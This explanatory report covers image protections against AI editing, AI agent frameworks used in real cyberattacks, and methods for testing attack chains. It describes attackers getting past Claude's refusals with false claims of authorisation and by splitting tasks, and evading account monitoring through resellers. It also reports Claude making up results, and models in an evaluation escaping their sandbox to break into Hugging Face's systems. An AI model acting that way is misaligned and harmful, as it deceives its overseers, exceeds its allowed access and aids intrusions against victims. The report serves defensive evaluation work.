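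One older purification method made the attacker's edits worse for five of the six protections because it also damaged the photo. But ordinary JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, cut FID by 9% to 52% and changed the protections' ranking. AdvPaint fell from first to fifth, while AdvDM rose from fourth to first. An owner who chose a protection by its single-editor score could therefore end up with one of the weaker ones after uploading the photo.

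Zhao and colleagues also explain why a perturbation's failure on an unfamiliar editor is worse than its failure on a program that only labels pictures. When a perturbation fails to fool a labeling program, the program gives the right label and leaves the file unchanged. An image editor draws a new picture, which may no longer contain the perturbation if the editor wasn't fooled. The stranger can then edit the new picture in any program, including the surrogate.

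To test whether the protections failed because they were old, the researchers redesigned three of them against a newer editor with a different architecture. The redesigned protections disrupted that editor's output, with FID scores between 118 and 126, but processing lowered the scores to between 52 and 57.

The study's evidence on commercial editors is weaker. Zhao and colleagues report that five widely used editing systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, edited protected pictures about as well as clean ones, but they provide only example pictures, not scores.

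They also tested imitation of artists, in which someone adapts a model to a particular artist's work. An automatic classifier detected the artist's style in at most 17% of imitations made from protected artworks, but in about 98% or more once those artworks had been processed.

### General tools against many protections

Until recently, removing an image protection generally required a method built for that type of protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models*, Xavier Pleimling, Sifat Muhammad Abdullah and colleagues tested in February 2026 whether this was still true. They ran eight case studies on six protection schemes, using general image models that they had not adapted to any of the schemes. The schemes included protections against deepfakes of faces and against style imitation, a hidden signal for tracing stolen training pictures, and several watermarks. The general models got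 past the protections, and they outperformed specialised removal methods in the four case studies that compared the two.

Watermarks do a different job from the other protections. A watermark does not stop anyone from editing a picture. It lets somebody check later where the picture came from, so Zhang and colleagues give it a condition of its own:

V(g(x̃)) = 1

V is a program that looks for the mark and returns 1 if it finds it. The processing term g is the same as before, and the mark must still be chosen before anyone knows what g will be. When processing removes a watermark, the owner loses evidence rather than control. Zhang and colleagues add that people can forge marks or move them to other pictures, so a mark that survives all processing could still mislead. In their view, a website might use a detected mark to label a picture or send it to a human reviewer, but not to judge the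 picture automatically.

Removing a protection is useful to an attacker only if it leaves the picture intact. Pleimling and colleagues therefore asked people to judge artworks after removing Mist, and found that the pictures kept their quality and style. They also designed two protection schemes to account for their own removal method, but both failed. They see some promise in watermarks that store the signal in a picture's coarse features, but very slight cropping destroyed the one they examined.

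The researchers' figures probably overstate what an attacker would achieve on a first attempt. In at least the first four case studies, they tried several variations of each tool and reported the one that worked best. An attacker editing a photo can do the same because the result is visible, but one removing a watermark usually can't see whether it is gone. Reporting the best variation therefore overstates the watermark-removal results more.

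Newer and larger image models removed protections better than older ones did, although nobody had built them to do that. A published photo may therefore become easier to edit every year, even if no one studies its protection.

### Designs that survive purification

Kim and colleagues designed BlurGuard around the idea that purification works because typical perturbations add too much fine detail to a photo, disturbing the mixture of coarse and fine detail found in natural photographs. People don't notice the excess, but a program that models what photographs usually look like can detect and remove it. BlurGuard divides the photo into regions with a segmenter, the same tool that helps attackers choose what to edit, and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region. The protected photo then keeps roughly the original's mixture of detail.

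Kim and colleagues tested it on 80 pictures with seven purification methods. For each picture, they counted only the method that weakened the protection most, as if the attacker always knew which one to pick. In the next table, a higher FID means stronger protection.

| Protection | FID before purification | FID after the worst purification | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 92.9% |
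| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48.4% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 45.6% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 38.9% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38.5% |

The 92.9% figure can make BlurGuard's advantage look larger than it was. BlurGuard kept nearly all of its effect after purification partly because it had much less effect than its rivals to begin with. It then led the best rival by about 10%, which is still an improvement, especially since its perturbation was also less visible than the others. The lead was larger when the edit redrew only part of a picture, where BlurGuard scored 163 against 134 for the next best protection.

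This test leaves out several parts of a realistic chain. The researchers applied the seven purification methods separately, but a photo may pass through a website's compression, an upscaler and a segmenter one after another. The seven methods also don't include shrinking a large photo. The result comes from only one open editor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. When other researchers later tried BlurGuard on three commercial editors, it offered hardly any protection.

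### Designs that survive resizing

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues introduced SRIM, a method designed to keep a protection working when an editor shrinks the photo. Earlier designers who considered resizing had usually optimised a protection for its average effect over many sizes. A protection can have a strong average effect and still be weak at the size an editor may happen to use. SRIM instead works out the range of sizes that editors might use for a given photo, tracks how well the perturbation works at several sizes in that range, and optimises mainly for those where it is weakest.

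In a test on 160 photos, averaging produced LPIPS scores of at least 0.473 at the middle sizes but only 0.382 at the smallest, where SRIM scored 0.466. SRIM never scored below 0.463 at any size, while the best published rival scored as low as 0.192. SRIM was also ahead on three other editors, although its lead was smaller on the largest.

Protecting an image across many sizes may still be possible. In a simplified model, Guo and colleagues show that the best guaranteed protection declines only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest sizes an editor might use. If that ratio quadrupled from 4 to 16, the upper limit on the guaranteed protection would fall only by half.

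Compression is still a serious problem. On a smaller set of 40 photos, SRIM's weakest score fell from 0.398 to 0.150 when the researchers compressed the shrunken photo. When they added random noise before compressing, it fell as low as 0.077, barely above the best published rival's 0.070. Websites that shrink photos usually compress them too, so the protection usually has to survive both.

The choice of editors also favoured the protection. Three of the four share an encoder, and Guo and colleagues designed the perturbation against it. For the fourth, they used that editor's own encoder. The test shows that one protected file can work on several related editors, but not that it would work on an editor whose encoder the owner has never seen. The researchers tested no closed commercial editors. Protecting one photo also took about three minutes on a professional graphics processor, which most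 people don't own.

Other recent work varies the instruction instead of the file. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its protection spoiled 85% and 91% of edits on two editors when the instructions differed from the one used in the design. This is useful because an owner can't know what a stranger will ask for. But varying the instruction changes neither g nor F, so the survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't count it as evidence that a protection works on other editors or survives removal.

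### Making commercial editors refuse

*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses the moderation filters of the large commercial editors, which check each picture before editing it and refuse if it appears to break their rules. It alters a photo so that it looks normal to people but resembles prohibited content to these filters. The editor then refuses to edit it, whatever the user asks for. The photo's owner can do this without knowing how the editor works, because open models give a good enough idea of what its filter is likely to reject.

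In tests on the image editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI, MIRAGE prevented more than 88% of edits on each. Older protections, including BlurGuard and one designed to carry over to other editors, had very low success rates. Those low rates are the strongest available evidence that a good result on an open surrogate editor is a poor predictor of results on commercial ones.

Ordinary processing had a limited effect. Blurring, compression, halving the size and taking a screenshot made almost no difference. Among the everyday changes, the square crop that social media sites use for previews lowered the rate most, to 72% on OpenAI's editor. Cutting the person out with a segmenter lowered it to just under 80% on Google's.

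MIRAGE was less effective against stronger attacks. If the attacker first cleaned the photo with an open image model, OpenAI's editor refused only 56% of the time, although some of the edits it did make were badly distorted. An attacker who knew how MIRAGE worked and tried to reverse it brought refusals down to 12.5% on two of the editors, but the resulting pictures no longer looked like the same person. When the attacker did the whole edit with an open model on their own computer, MIRAGE offered very little protection, because there was no filter to trigger. Nasery and colleagues suggest combining MIRAGE with an older kind of protection, which would help if the photo's owner correctly guessed which open model the attacker would use.

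The test used photos of up to about one megapixel, so it doesn't show what happens when a website shrinks a 12-megapixel photo before anyone edits it. It also shows results only for the time it was run. The researchers noticed that the results on xAI's editor changed considerably within June, apparently because the company updated its system without announcing it.

The greatest uncertainty is whether MIRAGE will keep working after future updates, because it depends on a mistake by the filter that companies have reasons to correct. Nasery and colleagues reply that companies would rather refuse some innocent pictures than risk producing illegal ones, so their filters will stay strict. This is plausible, but a filter can be strict about prohibited pictures and still learn to ignore faint perturbations. Other websites also run similar filters and might reject the owner's holiday photo as a breach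 of their rules.

### Comparing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues propose three scales for comparing protections whose designers measured success differently. The access scale records what the designer had to know about the editor in the test. "White-box" means that the protection was built on the same editor it later stopped, "gray-box" that the two editors shared some part, such as an encoder, and "black-box" that they were unrelated. Although white-box access is the worst case for an attack, it is the easy case for a protection, because an owner can rarely inspect the editor that a stranger will use.

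The processing scale runs from no processing, through routine changes such as compression, to deliberate removal. The maturity scale runs from laboratory tests, through outside evidence from commercial services or human judges, to sustained real-world use. The survey rates the first four protections in the table but not SRIM or MIRAGE, whose ratings come from applying the survey's definitions to the tests described above.

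| Protection | Access | Hardest processing tested | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | White-box | None | Laboratory |
| DiffusionGuard | Gray-box | Deliberate removal | Outside evidence (human judges) |
| AdvPaint | Black-box | Deliberate removal | Laboratory |
| BlurGuard | Black-box | Deliberate removal | Laboratory |
| SRIM | Gray-box | Deliberate removal | Laboratory |
| MIRAGE | Black-box | Deliberate removal | Outside evidence (commercial editors) |

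MIRAGE ranks best on the three scales combined. But the scales show which tests the researchers ran, not whether the protection passed them. AdvPaint has the highest rating for both access and processing, yet in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, its final score was less than two points from the score with no protection. DiffusionGuard's was less than one point from it.

The survey rates 34 protections against editing and related misuse of existing image generators, and the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers tested 18 against deliberate removal and eight on unrelated editors, but only five in both ways. They tested only two on commercial image or video generators, and none of the 34 has a record of sustained use.

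Researchers disagree about whether such protections are still worth using. Nasery and colleagues aim to make misuse harder, which stops a stranger who gives up after the first refusal, but they do not promise to stop a determined attacker. Pleimling and colleagues warn that many protections give a false sense of security. Both can be right, because the answer depends on what the image's owner would have done without the protection. Someone who was going to post her portrait anyway loses little by protecting it first, but someone who posts it only because a test showed a smeared image takes on a risk that the test didn't measure. Zhao and colleagues recommend using perturbations as one of several layers, together with records of where pictures come from and enforcement by the platforms that host them.

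## Agents that run ordinary hacking tools

Like image upscalers and segmenters, most of the tools that attackers use to break into computers have honest uses. Companies pay security professionals to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. These testers use scanners that list the services a network exposes, programs that check for known flaws and programs that guess weak passwords. Many of these tools are free and work the same way for anyone, so criminals use them too.

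### What an agent framework adds

Until recently, a person had to run each tool, read its output and decide what to do next. With an agent framework, a model does much of that work. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, explains that frameworks made for penetration testing can automate the stages of an intrusion and link them together. When attackers misuse these frameworks, intrusions become faster and require less skill.

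A framework can also run many tasks in parallel and keep a record of them, so it can try something else after a failure or resume an interrupted job days later.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case, investigated by Google, in which a criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and run a campaign in less than six hours. The campaign stole thousands of passwords and other credentials, and he ran it on the cloud systems of an organisation he had already broken into.

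A framework can help an attacker without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose one attempt in 500 succeeds. A person who makes ten attempts a day would average one success every 50 days, while a framework that makes 5,000 would average ten successes a day. Brown and colleagues defined uplift as a difference in success rates on a fixed set of tasks, so by their measure this framework would provide no uplift.

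### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

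The attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source security tools. The software they built themselves mainly connected Claude to those tools and tracked the results. Within this framework, Claude broke each attack into technical tasks and passed them to other instances of Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. In both, the person's share of the time was about 1% to 14%.

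However, time is a poor measure of who did the important work, because choosing a target or approving an attack takes very little time. Anthropic bases its estimate on the volume and pattern of the requests and on their pace, which reached several per second. Nobody could have typed requests that fast, but an ordinary program can also send requests quickly, so the pace alone doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

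Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is not a deliberate safeguard, and it should shrink as models improve. It is also weaker in hacking than in many other fields, because software can often check a result by trying it.

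The attackers bypassed Claude's trained refusal by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They then divided the work, which hid the purpose of each task. The open-source tools had no safeguard to bypass.

Account monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. By then some intrusions had succeeded, and banning the accounts could not by itself remove the attackers from those networks. There were also signs that they had passed their access to other teams.

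### Doubts about the evidence

Several outside researchers objected that the report gave too little evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers were getting so much more cooperation from AI models than everyone else.

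Beaumont's objection is correct. The 13-page report contains no such indicators and names no victims. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims, but outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure or the attribution to China. The company also says it could see only how the attackers used Claude, so it would have missed any use of another company's model.

The doubts apply less to Anthropic's admissions that Claude was fooled by a false story and made up results than to the estimate of Claude's autonomy. A company that sells AI models may benefit from making them look powerful, but it gains little by admitting such failures. Tentler's objection is also weaker now than in 2025, because other investigators have since found attackers using agents in much the same way.

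### Two operations in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, such frameworks had become common enough that Google published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), with advice on defending against them. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026).

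Two later reports describe particular operations. Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. On 1 December, Microsoft published *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, by Maniath and Jasmin (2026), which describes another operation. The table draws on coverage by Markovic, Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

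| | Google's case | Microsoft's case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Apparently French media, entertainment and education websites | An unnamed internet service provider |
| What investigators observed | A server holding attack software connected to several AI models, data stolen from victims and notes in Russian | Commands on the provider's servers, and a control page for the CyberStrikeAI framework at an address those servers contacted |
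| What they inferred | Russian speakers ran the first attack with no human involved at any stage | The attacker controlled a copy of CyberStrikeAI |
| What they left open | Which group or state was responsible | How the person and the AI divided the work |

Google's inference goes further beyond its evidence than Microsoft's. The software on the server, which Google calls exploit_agent, could find a flaw, write an attack and launch it unattended. But the server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and taking control of websites, and a note in one file described exploit_agent as a pilot. The stolen data shows that the operator had broken into something, but exploit_agent may not have done it alone. Google may well be right, and its analysts know more about the operation than these details show.

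Google's claim also differs from the one Anthropic made a year earlier, although both describe a first. The people behind the 2025 campaign that Anthropic reported still approved the main steps, but in Google's account nobody needed to.

Exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with models that ran locally, a kind of chain that single-model tests leave out. The operator could remove any refusals from the local models. The commercial models presumably had safeguards, but the work may not have triggered them. Exploit_agent analyzed newly published security fixes to work out which flaws they repaired. Defenders do the same to check whether their own systems are still exposed, so a model might help with this even if its safeguards were working.

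Many of the attacks that AI writes don't work. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a common programming language for websites. Within days, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared. Otto reports that most were useless and probably AI-generated. Defenders still lose time working out which ones are real.

Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. The increase is consistent with AI speeding up attacks, but none of it can be due to exploit_agent, which works from published fixes and so can find only flaws that somebody has already fixed.

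### The attack on the internet provider

Microsoft's case shows the attacker's speed more clearly. The Hacker News reports that he was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes, he had also planted software for controlling three more servers. The techniques were largely familiar. Geller (2026) reports in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* that the whole intrusion took only a few hours because much of the work ran in parallel.

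Much of what the attacker tried failed at first, but he changed accounts, tools and routes whenever something didn't work. When the servers couldn't connect directly to the outside, he had an alternative within minutes. These obstacles might have given defenders time to respond, but in this network they delayed him only briefly.

Microsoft considers this pattern of failure and adjustment typical of AI-enabled attacks. The pattern suggests AI use, but skilled people also adjust after failures, and Microsoft says its evidence does not show how the attacker carried out each action. Geller also reports seven other attacks, on governments, retailers, railways and others, which Microsoft calls only "likely" AI-enabled.

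CyberStrikeAI is an open-source framework whose maker intended it for authorised tests. ThreatBook acquired it in late September and discontinued it in November to try to stop the abuse. The tool is now harder for newcomers to find, but attackers can keep using the copies they already have or switch to alternatives. In the month before Microsoft's report, this attacker replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same server with a modified version of ARTEX.

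### Old weaknesses and cheap models

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, described a wider set of incidents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and ARTEX was the framework receiving most attention. Some of the attacks took services offline. Others gave the attackers a foothold, which an agent or a person then used to go further.

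The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* disputes that AI has given attackers new weapons. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. But attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost by combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC's chief technology officer quotes the post's main points in Whitehouse (2026), *CTO at NCSC Summary*.

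With an open model, the attacker can avoid all of the developer's safeguards. An illegal reseller instead sells access to a company's model through accounts that don't belong to the buyer. The model's refusals and filters should still work, but account monitoring becomes much weaker. If several buyers share one account, the company sees their requests mixed together, and if it bans the account, they can go to another reseller. Sun and colleagues studied what monitors can do when a service can't link an attacker's accounts, which is the situation that resellers offer their buyers.

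Other attackers steal access to AI services. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. In one case, an attacker used a leaked access token to set up AI services inside the victim's cloud account, so their supplier would have seen a legitimate customer.

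The price rise suggests that attackers still value commercial models even though open ones are free. If so, safeguards on commercial models still matter, because they protect something attackers want. But prices also rise when supply falls, for example when companies close stolen accounts faster.

The best defences against these attacks are established security practices rather than AI safeguards. Whitehouse urges organisations to get control of the systems they expose to the internet and to be ready to detect and respond to intrusions. Martin similarly describes the agency's message as being that AI hasn't made established practices obsolete, but leaves organisations that neglect them less room for error. A repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model the attacker uses, whereas a safeguard on a single model doesn't restrict the others. The frameworks may also be easier to detect than a careful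 human intruder. Markovic reports Google's finding that they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces, though Google expects them to become stealthier.

### Guarded models in attackers' logs

Programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave a log of the user's requests on the user's computer. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports findings from many of these logs, which Cisco Talos researchers collected from attackers' machines. These logs are an unusually direct record of how models with safeguards respond to real attackers.

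The models' safeguards gave little protection. Usually the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When a model did resist, that rarely stopped the attacker. One attacker switched to an uncensored model, which finished the task. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who floods websites with traffic to take them offline, but the tools for doing so already existed.

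The attacker who switched models did by hand what the experiments with pairs simulate. The first model refused, so he got his result from another that didn't. But most of the attackers in the logs didn't need a second model, because their claims persuaded the first one to help. This weakens the case that combinations are the main problem. A better single-model test would be a good start for models this easy to persuade.

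The logs can't show how often safeguards succeed in general, because the researchers could study only people who left logs, and someone who gave up at the first refusal would have left less to study. The collection also includes many people looking for flaws to report for a reward, which is often legal. Biasini says the main difficulty is supporting such work without helping criminals. A model that never accepted users' claims that their work was legitimate would fail the honest ones.

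The evidence on skill seems contradictory. Biasini finds that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices built malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how well attackers get AI systems and tools to work together, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers, and that technical skill no longer does.

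The two findings are easier to reconcile if orchestration is itself a skill. Someone who can't write an attack program may still be good at organising agents that can, and someone who can do neither will get poor results. The sources also differ, since the logs record what attackers tried to build, while Anthropic worked from summaries of activity on its own service. If Anthropic is right, tests of whether a model can explain or write something dangerous will miss much of what makes an attacker dangerous, unless they also measure what the attacker can do with the model inside a framework.

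### Agents that attackers can modify

A framework is also easy to change. Developers usually test a model's hacking ability with one fixed agent, but an attacker who gets a poor result can adjust the agent and try again. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei and colleagues measured the difference this makes by giving a simulated attacker a fixed computing budget to improve the agent.

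The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a collection of "capture the flag" exercises in which the player solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. With eight hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, and no outside help, the attacker could raise the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to its starting level. For example, an agent that began by solving 50 out of 100 exercises would end up solving more than 70.

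This is a large change for such a small budget, and it means an attacker could do better than a test of a fixed agent suggests. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because success is easy to check. The attacker knows at once whether he has found the hidden text, so he can keep the changes that help and discard the rest. By contrast, someone who modifies a model to give better answers about biology may need an expert to judge whether they have improved.

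The figure doesn't transfer directly to real attacks, since the exercises are puzzles rather than defended networks. Wei and colleagues distinguish between environments where an attacker can start afresh after a failure and those where a failure has lasting effects. In a real network, repeated wrong passwords may lock an account, and a clumsy attempt may alert someone. An attacker can still practise on his own copy of the software, where failures have no lasting effect, and then attack the real system once. He can also attack many organisations and accept that most attempts will fail, as the NCSC describes.

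The gain also depends on the starting agent. A carefully built agent has less room for improvement than a simple one, so evaluators cannot correct every score by adding 40%. To decide whether to release a model, it is more useful to compare the altered version with other models, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

The attacker in Wei and colleagues' experiments had no guarded model to consult, so they did not test a whole chain. The attacker that Jones and colleagues simulated could combine models but not adapt. An attacker like the operator of exploit_agent can change his framework after every failure and choose among several models for each step, so he could gain more than either kind of experiment would show.

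Tests of agents with few restrictions can themselves be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI relaxed its models' safeguards for an evaluation. According to Biasini, the models escaped their isolated environment, found and combined real flaws, and broke into Hugging Face's working systems. The models were pursuing the test's objective, and no attacker was involved. Evaluators therefore have to test such agents in an environment the agents can't escape, which becomes harder to build as the agents get better at the skill being tested.

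## How to test a whole chain

To test a whole chain, an evaluator chooses a harmful outcome, describes a particular attacker and lists the components he could get. She measures how often he can cause the outcome with all the components except the one she is interested in, then adds that component and measures again. Finally, she removes the components one at a time to see which ones he depends on.

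### Choosing the outcome

An evaluator who doesn't choose an outcome first will probably measure whatever is easiest to count, such as refusals. She also has to decide how close to real harm the test should go. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in 2026, reports two biology studies. AI looked much more dangerous in the one that ended with a written laboratory protocol, where non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people did the laboratory work themselves, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed it.

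CSIS compares an attacker's existing skills and resources to rungs on a ladder, and the harmful outcome to a gate he is trying to reach. AI can add rungs, but whether he reaches the gate depends on how many he already had. The same model can therefore be decisive for a well-equipped laboratory but useless to a beginner, so a test result means little unless testers specify the attacker's skills and resources.

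### Describing the attacker

Developers are often vague about the attacker they are guarding against. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) surveyed the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. One developer, Magic, described an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them, and several did not describe an attacker at all.

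Zhang proposes six attributes, each with four or five tiers, and suggests how each should affect the design of a test.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it affects in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into existing services | Extends what the field can do | How hard testers try to get round safeguards |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | None | Mastery | Which steps testers complete for the attacker in advance |
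| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Number of sessions and people |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Tools and equipment provided |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Computing budget |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Length of the test, including time to learn the tools |

Zhang applies the scheme to two imaginary attackers. One is a lone graduate researcher with expert training and several months, but under $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million and good technical skills, but at most a week and little specialised knowledge. They need different tests, even though a developer might call both "moderately capable". A test for the researcher should focus on whether the model helps with planning, while a test for the group should check whether it supplies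 the knowledge they lack.

The tiers also help testers decide which components to test. An attacker in the lowest technical tier uses only existing services. In the second tier he can run an open-weight model on his own machine, in the third he can build automated workflows around models, and in the fourth he can fine-tune models.

The classification is still untried. Zhang judged its quality himself and did not check whether two evaluators would put the same attacker in the same tiers. Some of the boundaries between tiers also rest on loosely related evidence. The time tiers for cyberattacks, for example, draw on how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them, which leaves out the time spent preparing. But even rough tiers would let readers see when two companies had tested against different attackers.

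### Measuring what each component adds

The list of components should include ordinary software, websites and altered open-weight models as well as AI companies' products. If it omits something the attacker has, the evaluator will underestimate the attacker's baseline success rate and credit the new component with help the attacker could have got elsewhere. Many comparisons give the unaided attacker only a search engine, but if the attacker can run a model without safeguards, the baseline has to include that model.

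When the evaluator adds the component under test, she keeps the tasks, budget and number of attempts the same. Otherwise a higher success rate might come from extra time rather than the component. But she should let the attacker change his plan. If he has to follow a procedure written for his old tools, he may never use the new component where it would help most.

If the full set has a high success rate, the evaluator then removes components to find out which ones produced it. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with image protections when they changed the editor and the processing separately and together. Removing a component also shows how much a developer could achieve by withdrawing or protecting it.

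Removing components one at a time can mislead an evaluator when two of them do the same job. Suppose an attacker has a guarded model and two equally good unguarded ones. If the evaluator removes either unguarded model, the attacker switches to the other and gets the same result, so she might conclude that neither matters. She would have to remove both to learn that he needs one of them. She should therefore also remove similar components as a group.

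### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a simulated attacker 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. The numbers are invented.

| What the attacker has | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Guarded model | 2 |
| Unguarded model | 8 |
| Both models | 40 |
| Both models, with a monitor on the guarded one | 25 |

Brown and colleagues define a model's uplift as the attacker's success rate with the model minus his rate without it, so the guarded model's uplift is 40 − 8 = 32 percentage points. Working separately, the two models completed at most ten different tasks between them, so at least 30 of the 40 successes were on tasks that neither completed alone.

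The monitor prevents 40 − 25 = 15 successes. That is 37.5% of the total (15 of the 40), but 47% of the uplift (15 of the 32), because the attacker could complete eight tasks without the guarded model. No safeguard on the guarded model can bring the attacker's success rate below 8%, since the attacker can always stop using it. A monitor that blocked every request would reach 8% but make the service useless, so the 15-point reduction is hard to judge unless the evaluator also reports how many honest users the monitor blocks.

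With only 100 tasks, chance has a large effect on these figures. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.40 and n = 100, the formula gives a plausible range of 31% to 50% for the rate for both models. Narrowing this to about five points either side would require roughly 370 tasks. The real uncertainty is greater, because the formula treats the tasks as a random sample of what attackers want to do, which they rarely are.

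The monitor's effect is less certain than the uplift. The evaluator used the same tasks with and without the monitor, so she can compare the results task by task. If all 25 tasks completed despite the monitor were among the original 40, the 95% interval for the 15-point reduction runs from about 8 to 22 points. If she had used different tasks, it would run from about 2 to 28. Keeping the result for each task therefore makes the estimate much more precise without any extra testing.

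In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to express uplift as a ratio. Here it would be 40 / 8 = 5, or 25 / 8 ≈ 3.1 with the monitor. A ratio is easy to explain and lets readers compare tasks with different scoring systems. If the attacker never succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

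But a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is also fivefold, and an attacker who already succeeds half the time can at most double his rate. The ratio is also very uncertain when the baseline is small. In this example, its 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 10. Giving both success rates lets readers calculate the ratio or the difference themselves.

### Too many combinations

Two models can be paired in only one way, but ten components form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Trying each combination once on 100 tasks would take 16,500 runs. Ten attempts per task would take 165,000, and repeating everything with a monitor would double that. Computers can handle this many runs, but people can't check all the results. At five minutes per run, an expert would need 1,375 hours to check even the smallest set, 16,500 runs.

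Testing takes less work if the evaluator begins by giving the attacker all ten components. If he rarely succeeds, and he is good at choosing among his tools, smaller combinations are unlikely to do better. If he often succeeds, the evaluator can leave out each component in turn, which makes 11 arrangements to test instead of 165. These tests won't identify every dangerous set, which a computer may be unable to do even when all the rules are known, but they do show which components to examine further.

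Incident records can narrow the choice further. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose seven types of attack, such as phishing, by how common each was, how much damage it did and how much AI was likely to help. They then used records of past break-ins and expert estimates to find each type's bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. Their attack chains are made up of stages rather than tools, but an evaluator can use the bottlenecks to see where one more tool would help an attacker most.

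Other records show which tools attackers have combined. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. It also describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, an open-weight model, though OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers typically use AI together with websites and social media accounts. These cases are a reason to test a text model with a video model, for example, before testing two similar text models together.

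Records of past attacks contain only what somebody detected, and each company sees mainly its own part of an operation. An evaluator who relied on these records alone would test only attacks that had already been detected. She could also spend part of her budget testing combinations of tools chosen at random from those that appear in no record.

When a new component appears, the tester doesn't have to start again. An eleventh component adds 10 pairs and 45 triples to test, and the earlier results remain valid for the versions she tested. If the new component is a better version of one on the list, she can first substitute it for the old one and repeat the most successful combinations. An update to a listed component requires the same retesting, even if its name hasn't changed.

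### The UK tests on fraud

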